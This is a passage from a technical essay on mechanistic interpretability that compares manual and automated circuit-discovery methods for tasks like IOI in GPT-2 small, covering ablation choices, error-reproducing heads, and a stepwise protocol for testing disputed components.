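Conmy and colleagues compared values from corrupted prompts with zeros as replacement values. The table shows how well ACDC and Subnetwork Probing (SP), the learned-mask method, recovered the edges of the reference circuits, measured by area under the curve. The first three circuits were found by hand, and the last two belong to the compiled models.

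| Task | ACDC, corrupted prompts | ACDC, zeros | SP, corrupted prompts | SP, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Running share of a symbol in a list | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, its match with the manual IOI circuit was only slightly better than random guessing. The researchers who found the three manual circuits had replaced activations with averages or with values from other prompts, so algorithms that use similar replacements have an advantage when those circuits are the reference. The weak match is therefore not clear evidence that zero ablation selects the wrong components.

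Zeros did better as replacement values in the compiled models, which provide a more independent test. That result may not extend to ordinary language models. Zero probably means that a signal is absent in a compiled model, but in GPT-2 small it can be an unusual value that disrupts later components.

The third algorithm, HISP, appears not to depend on the replacement value, since most of its results are identical to three decimal places. This is surprising because its formula includes the replacement value. These results are weak evidence that gradient methods are more robust.

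On another task, continuing a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues found that all three methods generally reached a lower loss with zeros as the replacement values. They suggest that zeros may do more to disable components that work against the correct answer. If so, the lower loss would come partly from removing components that the model normally uses.

Circuits found with one replacement value may also fail with another. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted their copying circuits with resample ablation. When tested the same way, the circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. When the researchers instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models. When they used averages, the circuits answered 14% to 68% of prompts correctly. Extraction had evidently left out components whose ordinary output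 the model depends on, because the corrupted prompts were supplying that output.

They also used these tests to examine a small advantage that edges specific to one frequency band had on that band. The advantage disappeared when the replacement values were zeros, which they took as a sign that resample ablation had produced it. The evidence for this is limited. In the three largest models, accuracy with zeros was too low for a difference to show. With averages, the advantage in these models was two to four times as large as with resampling, but was not statistically significant.

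Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, proposed choosing the replacement value by its effect. Optimal ablation sets a component's output to the constant a that does the least damage:

effect = min over a of the average loss with the component fixed at a, minus the normal loss

Zero and the overall average are both constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. If researchers test each component separately in the intact model and use the same threshold, optimal ablation will select either the same components as zero or mean ablation or a subset of them. It would drop the component that always outputs 5, because fixing it at 5 changes nothing. The same rule does not hold for values from paired corrupted prompts, which can vary with the sentence template and so may preserve information that no single constant could.

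### Errors and answers to different questions

Dropping a component that has the same output on both prompts is an error only if researchers present the circuit as everything the model needs for the task. Zero ablation, by contrast, can correctly include a component that the model needs for almost any text, but its inclusion doesn't show that the component helps the model choose between "Mary" and "John".

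Circuits for different templates can each be correct for their own prompts. But one template's circuit may not be the circuit for IOI in general, and an average over all templates may not describe how the model handles any particular prompt.

Cancellation across positions is an error under any of these questions. If an edge raises the correct answer's score through one position and lowers it through another, the two effects can cancel, leaving the edge's own score near zero even though the model uses the edge at both positions. Ranking an edge highly for many small effects is easier to defend, since their total may be large, but the high rank is not evidence that the edge performs a specific step.

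## Omitted heads behind the model's wrong answers

GPT-2 small gives the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, but circuits for the task usually give the right name on those prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured this mismatch and searched for the attention heads responsible. Adding those heads to the manual circuit made it reproduce most of the model's errors, which is strong evidence that the manual circuit omits something the model uses.

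The manual study explained only one kind of error. Because the model discards the repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected it to fail if the correct name was repeated as well. When they repeated it by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. Standard IOI prompts mention the correct name only once, so the model's errors on them must have another cause.

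### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues compared each circuit's answer with the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. For IOI, the answer is whichever of the two names has the higher score. They used two measures:

- Correct agreement is the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- Error agreement is the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

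The model made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always gave the correct name would match the model on 99.1% of all prompts but on none of those errors. A circuit that chose between the two names at random would match it on about half of all prompts and half of the errors.

The table shows results for the manual circuit and three automated ones, with both mean and resample ablation. The figures for Edge Pruning, a learned-mask method, are averages over three runs.

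| Circuit | Size | Correct, mean | Errors, mean | Correct, resample | Errors, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With mean ablation, the manual circuit came within 5% of the model's average logit difference, yet it gave the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. With resample ablation, it agreed with the model more often on prompts the model got wrong, but less often on prompts the model got right. Both rates moved towards 50%, as they would if the replacement values were adding noise, so the first change is weak evidence that the circuit explains more errors. EAP-IG did best, but its circuit contains about a fifth of the model's edges.

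The results for the docstring task are more mixed. The model was wrong on 35% of these prompts, and to match an error, a circuit had to choose the same wrong argument from 14 candidates. With mean ablation, the manual circuit matched 77.1% of correct answers and 35.8% of errors. Resample ablation narrowed the gap to eight points, but mainly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%. With mean ablation, EAP-IG's circuit matched 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors. An automated circuit can therefore reproduce errors as well as it reproduces correct answers, although this one missed about a third of each.

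Errors might be harder to reproduce because the model's scores for the two names are often close, so a small disturbance changes the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that had almost the same margin between the top two scores. For the manual IOI circuit with mean ablation, the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors shrank only from 84 to 80 points. For EAP-IG, it shrank from 57 to 40 points with mean ablation and from 46 to 22 with resample ablation. Small margins explain much of EAP-IG's gap but little of the manual circuit's.

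Margins mattered more on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions. A circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1's edges matched 80.0% of all the model's correct answers, but only 46.7% of the correct answers paired with errors. It matched a larger share of the errors, 54.9%.

### Why the automated circuits share the problem

ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all used KL divergence here. This should favour circuits that reproduce the model's errors as well as its correct answers, but all three methods averaged the divergence over many prompts. The model answered only 135 of the 13,000 prompts in the IOI discovery set wrongly. Suppose that removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.2 on each of those 135 prompts and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by only about 0.002, which is below ACDC's threshold of 0.003, so ACDC would remove the edge.

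KL divergence also gives no extra weight to a change in the answer. If the logit for "John" is 0.2 higher than the logit for "Mary" in the model but 0.2 lower in the circuit, the divergence over the two names is about 0.020. The divergence is about the same if the circuit lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5 on a prompt the model answers correctly, which leaves the answer unchanged.

Giving errors more influence on ACDC's search helped, but it made the circuit worse on the prompts the model gets right:

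| Prompts used for the search | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 9.3% | 98.7% |
| Original mixture, with errors given half the total weight | 37.0% | 91.0% |
| 500 errors and 500 correct answers | 44.2% | 91.4% |

The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Gemma-2 using ARC-Challenge, the model answered 38% of the discovery examples wrong. Yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

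### The search for missing heads

The manual circuit includes each head only at a particular kind of token position, such as the second "John" or the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues treated each combination of head and position as a separate node and looked for more to add. Of the 3,600 combinations (144 heads at 25 kinds of position), 3,574 were not yet in the circuit. As in the manual study, they used mean ablation and left all the MLPs running.

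They started from the manual circuit and repeated the following steps on 42,584 prompts, which included 463 model errors:

1. They gave each candidate node a gate, with 0 for its average output and 1 for its normal output. A gradient estimated how much opening each gate would move the circuit towards the model's answers.
2. They tested the most promising nodes exactly, with every gate fully open or closed. The tests covered the top four nodes individually and in pairs, and larger groups of the top 4, 8 and 16.
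3. They kept the addition with the best overall score.
4. They tried removing earlier additions, and accepted a removal if the score did not fall.

The score was

J = A_err − 8 · max(0, d − 0.005) − λP

where A_err is error agreement, d is the loss of correct agreement compared with the manual circuit, and P is the average number of added nodes per prompt. They ran the search with λ at 0.0005 and at 0.002. The first half point of lost correct agreement costs nothing, but each further point cancels eight points of error agreement.

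Suppose the first addition has four nodes, raises error agreement by 6 points and lowers correct agreement by 1 point. The penalty for lost agreement is 8 × 0.005 = 0.04. With the smaller λ, the penalty for size is 0.002. The score therefore rises by 0.06 − 0.04 − 0.002 = 0.018.

The final circuit is the smallest extension that kept at least 90% of the best gain in error agreement while losing no more than half a point of correct agreement, measured on another 17,416 prompts with different pairs of names. It adds 63 nodes to the original circuit's 26.

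### How many errors the extended circuit recovered

The model got 225 of the 26,000 new prompts in the final test wrong. The extended circuit gave the same wrong answer on 169 of them, while the manual circuit did so on 32. The extended circuit matched 98.93% of the model's correct answers, compared with 99.34% for the manual circuit.

| Circuit | Error agreement |
|---|---|
| Manual | 14.2% |
| Manual, with a fixed bias towards the subject's name | 20.4% |
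| Manual, with a matched random extension | 29.3% (median) |
| Manual, with the 63 selected nodes | 75.1% |

Zhang and colleagues used the fixed bias to test whether the new nodes merely make the circuit favour "John" more often. They set the bias so that it lowered correct agreement to the same 98.93%. It reproduced few of the model's errors, so the nodes must help determine which prompts the circuit gets wrong.

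The random extensions had the same structure as the selected one but used different nodes. The best of them reached only 41.3%. The median random extension still doubled the manual circuit's error agreement, which suggests that many omitted heads have some influence on the errors.

The improvement also held with resample ablation, although the search had used averages as replacement values. Adding the nodes raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%, so under resample ablation they helped the circuit reproduce the model's correct answers as well as its errors.

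An overall agreement score would hardly show the effect of the extension. With mean ablation, the extended circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so total agreement rose by only 31 prompts out of 26,000. The agreement figures also imply that the extended circuit chose the subject's name on about 445 prompts, while the model did so on only 169 of these, so a wrong answer from the circuit is still a poor sign that the model is wrong too.

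### Object words and the S-Inhibition Heads

Zhang and colleagues traced how the 137 newly recovered errors arose. In one, the model completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". In the manual account, what Courtney gives does not affect which name the model chooses.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object to later parts of the model. This changes the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to the repeated name. With changed queries, the S-Inhibition Heads attend differently to the second "Courtney" and pass on an altered signal, so the Name Mover Heads attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

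To test this route, the researchers took the change in what the S-Inhibition Heads read from the repeated name and inserted it into the queries of the manual circuit's Name Mover Heads, including the negative and backup ones. With the keys and values kept fixed, this reproduced the wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts, although the heads that selected the name were all in the manual circuit.

A second experiment tested the influence of the object word. The researchers replaced the information that the added heads retrieved from the object with what they would have retrieved from "snack". They left the prompt and the heads' attention weights unchanged. The model's answer changed to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers repeated the replacement but held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The other 39 therefore did not require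 any change in those outputs.

The experiment doesn't show what matters about the object. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier found that the manual circuit's output differed most from the model's on prompts with objects such as "kiss" and "necklace". When the corrupted prompts had the same object and place as the originals, the average KL divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59. This suggests that the model uses information about the object or the place that the circuit doesn't carry. But on the prompts where they differed most, the model was right and the circuit was wrong, so the missing information doesn't only cause errors.

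Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found an even larger effect of the object. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of prompts in which someone gives "the keys", compared with 7.5% for seven other objects. But they counted any first word other than the correct name as a failure. The model may often have continued with a word like "the", so their result doesn't show that "keys" makes the model predict the subject's name.

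### How the first layer changes the correct name

The second mechanism begins at the correct name, where the extension restores the outputs of heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10. These heads and later MLPs change how the model represents the name, and therefore the keys that the Name Mover Heads use to find it.

In one example, the correct answer is "Katie" but the model answers "Vanessa". The changed keys make a Name Mover Head retrieve less from "Katie" and a Negative Name Mover Head retrieve more from it. Both changes lower the score of "Katie", because the negative head reduces the score of the name it attends to.

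Inserting only the changed keys at the correct name into the manual circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Inserting the keys from either mention of the subject, or from all the remaining positions, reproduced none. At least 18 errors can result from either change alone, because 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137.

The manual circuit includes heads 0.1 and 0.10 as Duplicate Token Heads, but only at the second mention of the subject. It omits what they do at the correct name, and comparing the two circuits by heads alone would not show this difference.

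### The case for a manual gap

The two mechanisms act in places that the manual study left largely unexamined. Wang and colleagues expected the Name Mover Heads' keys at the correct name to contain little information about the task, so they traced the queries instead. They found no significant direct effect through the S-Inhibition Heads' queries and acknowledged that they didn't understand these heads' attention patterns.

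Their method made any influence from the object especially hard to find. Their three-name prompts changed only the names, so patching a head left most of its information about the object in place. They also averaged the effects over prompts that the model almost always got right.

The automated circuits need a somewhat different explanation, because the corrupted prompts that Zhang and colleagues used could change the object and place as well as the names. For these circuits, the more likely causes are that errors are rare and that losing each one carries only a small penalty.

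The evidence for a gap in the manual circuit is strong because several kinds of test agree. The added nodes worked on new prompts, did much better than random ones, and still helped under a different form of ablation. The researchers could also produce or correct particular errors by changing the signals the nodes affect. For most extra heads in automated circuits, the only evidence is a high score. The core of the manual account still holds, however, because the wrong answers pass through its S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads.

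About a quarter of the errors in the final test remained unexplained, and the counts for the two mechanisms cover only errors that the extension recovered. On another 5,200 prompts, the extension reduced correct agreement by 0.85 points, exceeding the search's half-point limit. The search selected nodes because they reproduced errors, so a node's inclusion doesn't show that it matters when the model is right.

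The detailed analysis covers one circuit for one task in GPT-2 small, and errors can arise differently elsewhere. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes a case in which ACDC's circuits for right and wrong answers shared all their primary edges but differed in how strongly particular neurons responded. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), Rai, Moran and colleagues studied how seven models close nested parentheses in code, and attributed the errors to unreliable components that outweigh reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. A circuit containing only the reliable components would do the task well but leave out the cause of the errors.

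## Tests that separate a manual gap from a method artifact

The case for adding 63 nodes to the manual IOI circuit was strong because several kinds of test supported it. Researchers can run similar tests on a single disputed component, though nobody appears to have done this for heads such as 9.2 and 11.11. The table lists six steps for testing a head that only an algorithm found.

| Step | Result that supports the head | What this result rules out |
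|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the search with other thresholds, seeds and prompts | Most runs return the head | A lucky threshold or sample |
| 2. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure the effect exactly | The output clearly changes on new prompts | An error in an estimated score, or an effect that exists only after the search has cut other parts |
| 3. Change the measure and the replacement value | The effect keeps its direction and approximate size | An effect that depends on one measure or one form of ablation |
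| 4. Ablate the head together with suspected substitutes | The damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects | The idea that a small separate effect makes the head irrelevant |
| 5. Add the head to the manual circuit | It helps more than nearly all random additions of the same size | The possibility that any addition would help |
| 6. Test a specific hypothesis about its role | Targeted patches have the predicted effect and control patches do not | General disruption of the model |

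When only the manual circuit contains a head, researchers reverse step 5. They remove the head from the circuit and compare the damage with the effect of removing heads they had added at random.

### Repeating the search

The first step produces an inclusion frequency, the share of runs that return the component. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) calculated this frequency for edges in graphs whose nodes are learned features instead of heads and MLPs. Each graph was pruned at several settings, and its edges were sorted into "core" (kept every time), "contingent" (kept at least half the time) and "noise" (kept less often). In one analysis with three settings, 2.5% of the edges were core and 73% were noise.

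A useful set of ACDC runs varies the prompts and the search order as well as the threshold. If only the threshold changes, each looser setting may keep nearly all the edges that the stricter ones keep. The edges that appear in every run would then be nearly the same as the strictest circuit, and the other runs would add little information about which edges are robust.

Even well-chosen runs measure an edge's stability, which is only loosely related to its importance. In Parekh's data, the correlation between an edge's inclusion frequency and an approximate measure of its ablation effect was 0.29. It can also be wrong to label a head "noise" because it appears in only some runs. If the search order determines which of two interchangeable heads ACDC keeps, each may appear in about half the runs even though the model uses both. If one head appears whenever the other is missing, that is a reason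 to ablate them together in step 4.

It can be better to give no answer in borderline cases. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for image models that includes a component only if its estimated inclusion probability passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Across 40 random seeds, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. The overlap is high partly because the method leaves out the components most likely to change between runs.

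Current searches for circuits in language models seem much less stable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight kinds of choice, including the ablation, the measure and the size of the circuit, using only options from published implementations. At a fixed size, the circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but a single run is weak evidence for any one component. This result covers one model and one task.

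### Measuring the effect directly

Exact ablation avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but an edge's effect can still vary between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that it varied widely. They recommend drawing repeated samples of the prompts and reporting how much the results change.

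The average effect is still meaningful despite this variation, but the variation determines how many prompts researchers need. Suppose a head's average effect is 0.05 and its standard deviation across prompts is 0.5. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts it is 0.05, as large as the effect, and with 10,000 it is 0.005. The prompts should also be ones the search didn't use, because a search tends to select components whose effects happened to look large in its sample.

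ACDC already measures its effects exactly, but in a graph with other edges removed. So for an ACDC circuit, step 2 mainly tests whether the head also matters in the intact model. This is still unclear for head 1.0 in the docstring model.

In step 3, a change in the effect can also be informative. An effect that appears only when the replacement values are zeros, or only when measured by KL divergence, can be real but unrelated to the choice between the two names.

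Step 4 matters most when the head's own effect is small, since another head may be compensating for its loss.

### Comparison with random additions

If adding a head improves the manual circuit, that is weak evidence that the head belongs there unless adding other heads would have helped less. In the study of IOI errors, even random extensions doubled the manual circuit's agreement with the model's wrong answers, so Zhang and colleagues needed them as a baseline. Testing a single head in GPT-2 small doesn't require random sampling, because only 118 heads lie outside the manual circuit. Researchers can add each one in turn and see where the disputed head ranks.

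A circuit that beats random additions may not be the only good one. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random subgraphs of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100. When they removed each circuit from the model, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. The circuits differed in many of their edges, so several different circuits for the same task can pass both tests.

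### Formal tests of manual and automated circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar comparisons into statistical tests of whole circuits. Three of these tests set strict standards:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often. The circuit should do better on 40% to 60% of prompts.
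- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges.

The minimality test is the most useful for a disputed component. For an edge e in a circuit C, it measures

δ(e, C) = the average of |s(C, x) − s(C∖e, x)| over prompts x

where s is the task score and C∖e is the circuit without the edge. To find out how large δ is for an unnecessary edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path from the input to the output, then remove one of the new edges. They repeat this 10,000 times for the larger circuits and 1,000 times for the smaller ones. An edge should have a larger effect than 90% of these random edges. The test starts by assuming that it does, and calls the edge unnecessary only if there is strong evidence against this, after correcting for the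 number of edges tested.

They applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Known from the program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences | ACDC | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Manual | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Manual | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Manual | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

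The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass but the appendix reports a failure. According to the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out clearly from random edges. The random edges on this task had effects close to zero, so even an edge that stood out could be unimportant.

The IOI circuit stayed about as faithful after roughly 20% of its edges were removed, and the Greater-Than circuit after about 50% were removed. Shi and colleagues used Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge version of the Greater-Than circuit, which links whole groups of components. Many of its removable edges may therefore come from that linking rule, and an algorithm may be right to omit them.

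The table includes only one automated circuit, found in a two-layer model on a different task, so it can't show that automated circuits are better in general. ACDC also drops any edge whose removal barely matters, which gives its circuits an advantage on minimality. But a circuit made up entirely of necessary edges can still lack much of what the model uses. The automated circuit in the table did worst on equivalence, outperforming the model on only 3% of inputs, compared with 24% for the IOI circuit.

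Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests against random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But when values from corrupted prompts replaced the removed parts, removing these circuits did more damage than removing the whole model. A model that runs entirely on corrupted values may favor neither answer, while partial ablation can push it towards the wrong one. So greater damage from an ablation is not always evidence that the removed parts do more of the task.

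### Searching a scrambled model

Random additions test one circuit, but they don't show whether the search would have found a circuit in any model. To address this, Conmy and colleagues shuffled the query, key and value matrices of the small model that continues repeated sequences, and called the result a reset network. The shuffling destroyed the model's ability to do the task but kept properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer. They then ran each algorithm on the reset network, with the trained model's output as the target.

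The algorithms did much better on the trained model, but HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made some progress on the scrambled one with zeros as replacement values. Subnetwork Probing did so to some extent with values from corrupted prompts as well. The graph has 305 edges and so up to 2³⁰⁵ possible subgraphs, some of which can evidently bring the output closer to the target without any mechanism for the task.

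*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine, because an effect can be much larger than chance but no larger than in a randomised network. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The paper also suggests milder controls, such as resetting a single block of the model or using a partly trained version.

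To test a disputed head, researchers could reset its layer and repeat the search. If the heads in that layer scored just as highly as before, their scores would probably reflect the layer's position or the size of its activations. A large drop in the scores would rule out that explanation, but it would not show what the disputed head does.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

It may seem simpler to compare the circuits with and without the head and choose the more faithful one. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this choice is wrong. They gave each circuit two scores:

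- F, the faithfulness score, is the average KL divergence from the model with a minus sign, so higher is better.
- Q is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model. (For Greater-Than, any later year counts as correct.)

A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the lower Q had the higher F. Q was always computed using values from other prompts as replacements, while F was also computed using averages and zeros.

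In the first experiment, which involved no search, Geng and colleagues started from known circuits and swapped some components for others, keeping all versions of a circuit the same size. With values from other prompts, F misranked 6.1% of the pairs for IOI and 4.4% for Greater-Than. With zeros, the error rate for Greater-Than rose to 53.4%, and the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q about 26 points lower on average.

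They then compared circuits of equal size from four algorithms, including Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects edges. The table combines results from four tasks in pretrained language models. The last column shows how much lower Q was, on average, for the favoured circuit than for the other circuit in pairs that were misranked when F used values from other prompts.

| Method | Misranked, other prompts | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros | Average loss in Q, other prompts |
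|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The losses in the last column are small. Q is computed from 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, a single different answer changes Q by a third of a point. Some of these reversals may therefore be chance differences between nearly equal circuits. The 26-point loss on Greater-Than is much less likely to be due to chance.

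Using several measures reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to the replacement values, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. One circuit may perform better than another on these inputs without being closer to how the model works. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both the original and new prompts. The replacement values can therefore determine which circuit scores higher. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuits could not compute themselves, so restoring them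 is not a better way to score circuits.

A higher Q would not settle the dispute either, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. If adding a head improves the manual circuit's faithfulness, the head may be part of the mechanism, or it may only compensate for the replacement values. The head's effect in the intact model and its specific role are better evidence of whether it belongs to the mechanism.

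### Testing a specific role

A hypothesis about a head's role should predict where the head attends, what it writes, which later components use its output, and which interventions will have no effect. Attention patterns are the first check but weak evidence alone, because a head can attend to a name without changing the answer. Researchers can calculate a copy score for a head that appears to copy names, as Wang and colleagues did for the Name Mover Heads. For a head that influences other heads, they need to show that its output changes those heads' queries, keys or values.

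Targeted patching then changes only the signal specified in the hypothesis. In the IOI error study, for example, changing the keys at the correct name reproduced errors, but changing them at other positions did not. If it had, the experiment would have shown only that the Name Mover Heads are easy to disrupt.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends targeted interventions when several mechanisms in a model can each produce the behaviour. In that case, ablation results may fit several explanations equally well. Targeted patching can also mislead because it can activate a normally dormant pathway, so a convincing account should also fit what the head does in ordinary runs.

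### Agreement based on the same evidence

Manual and automated circuit searches both rely mostly on ablation. If a replacement value creates an effect that does not occur in normal runs, both searches can pick up that effect. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

In the docstring comparison, Conmy and colleagues took their prompts, including the corrupted ones, from the manual study. ACDC and the manual search agreed on five heads, but any misleading feature of those prompts could have affected both searches.

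If an ablation study finds a head, finding it again by analyzing the model's weights or normal runs supports it better than a second ablation study on the same prompts, because the evidence is more independent. For example, the weight analysis of head 10.7 didn't use IOI prompts, and ACC++ traces circuits without corrupted prompts.

### Effect or role as the condition for inclusion

If a head passes the first five steps but nobody can say what it does, one view is that it should stay out of the explanation until someone can. A list of components with measured effects doesn't explain how the model finds "Mary", and hundreds of unexplained edges can make it hard to find the few that account for most of the effect. Stating the head's role also makes the explanation easier to disprove, because it lets us predict what will happen on new prompts.

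The opposing view is that a measured effect is enough. If removing the head changes the answer, a circuit without it will mispredict the effect of that intervention, whether or not anyone understands the head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports part of this view, since it judges explanations by how well they help people predict and control a system.

Requiring nodes to have a known role before counting them would have been a mistake in the study of IOI errors. Zhang and colleagues selected the extra nodes because those nodes reproduced the model's wrong answers, and only then traced how the answers arose. ACDC follows the same order, because Conmy and colleagues treat interpretation as a separate step after the search. But a non-zero effect alone would not be enough to count a node, since most heads in GPT-2 small influence later heads at least slightly.

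Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S3martCirc*, argue that a component's importance and its role depend on each other, so their method learns both together instead of in two steps. It assigns each component one of only two roles by measuring how much the component changes the similarities between tokens. "Functional" components transform information, and "passthrough" components mainly move it.

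On an acronym task in GPT-2, removing the components the method selected reduced accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary activation patching. The patching result had a standard deviation of 38 points over three runs. The two roles Zheng and colleagues use are also too general to settle most disputes. They class Name Mover Heads as functional and S-Inhibition Heads as passthrough, but these labels don't explain how either group helps the model choose "Mary".

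It is better to apply the two standards to different claims. A circuit presented as containing what the model uses should include every component with a reliable effect above a stated size, with a label on those whose role is unknown. An explanation of how the model solves the task should rely only on components whose roles have evidence behind them. An unexplained head can then reveal a gap in the manual circuit before anyone knows how to change the manual explanation.

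### An invented case

Suppose ACDC finds an extra head, X, for the IOI task in layer 8 of a model like GPT-2 small. The intact model's logit difference is 3.50. All results in this example are invented.

| Step | Invented result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the search | X appears in 34 of 40 runs, and all six absences are at the highest threshold | Its selection is not an accident of the sample, but its effect is modest |
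| 2. Ablate X exactly | The logit difference falls by 0.14 on 2,000 new prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.17 | X matters in the intact model |
| 3. Change the method | The fall is 0.12 with averages and 0.30 with zeros, and KL divergence also shows an effect | The effect is robust, but zeros exaggerate its importance for this task |
| 4. Ablate a possible substitute | An S-Inhibition Head has an effect of 0.40 alone, and ablating it with X has an effect of 0.75 | The two heads partly compensate for each other, because 0.75 exceeds 0.40 + 0.14 |
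| 5. Add X to the manual circuit | The KL divergence falls from 0.44 to 0.39, and only one of the other 117 heads outside the circuit helps more | The improvement is unusual for a single added head |

The fourth result suggests that X is itself an S-Inhibition Head. If so, it should attend from the end of the prompt to the second "John", and its output should change the Name Mover Heads' queries so that those heads attend less to "John".

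X gives 46% of its attention to the second "John". When researchers patch only X's path to the Name Mover Heads' queries, the logit difference falls by 0.11, which is most of X's total effect. Patching X's paths to those heads' keys and values, or its direct path to the output, changes the logit difference by no more than 0.01. When researchers replace X's output with its value from a prompt in which "Mary" is the repeated name, the Name Mover Heads attend less to "Mary" and more to "John", as predicted.

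If ablating X in the intact model, alone or together with its likely substitutes, had changed nothing, its place in the circuit would probably have been an artifact of earlier removals. If X had passed the first five steps but failed the last, it would have belonged in the circuit, but its role would have been unknown.

As it stands, X exposes a small gap in the manual circuit, which is missing a weak S-Inhibition Head. The manual explanation needs to include this head, but it doesn't need a new mechanism.
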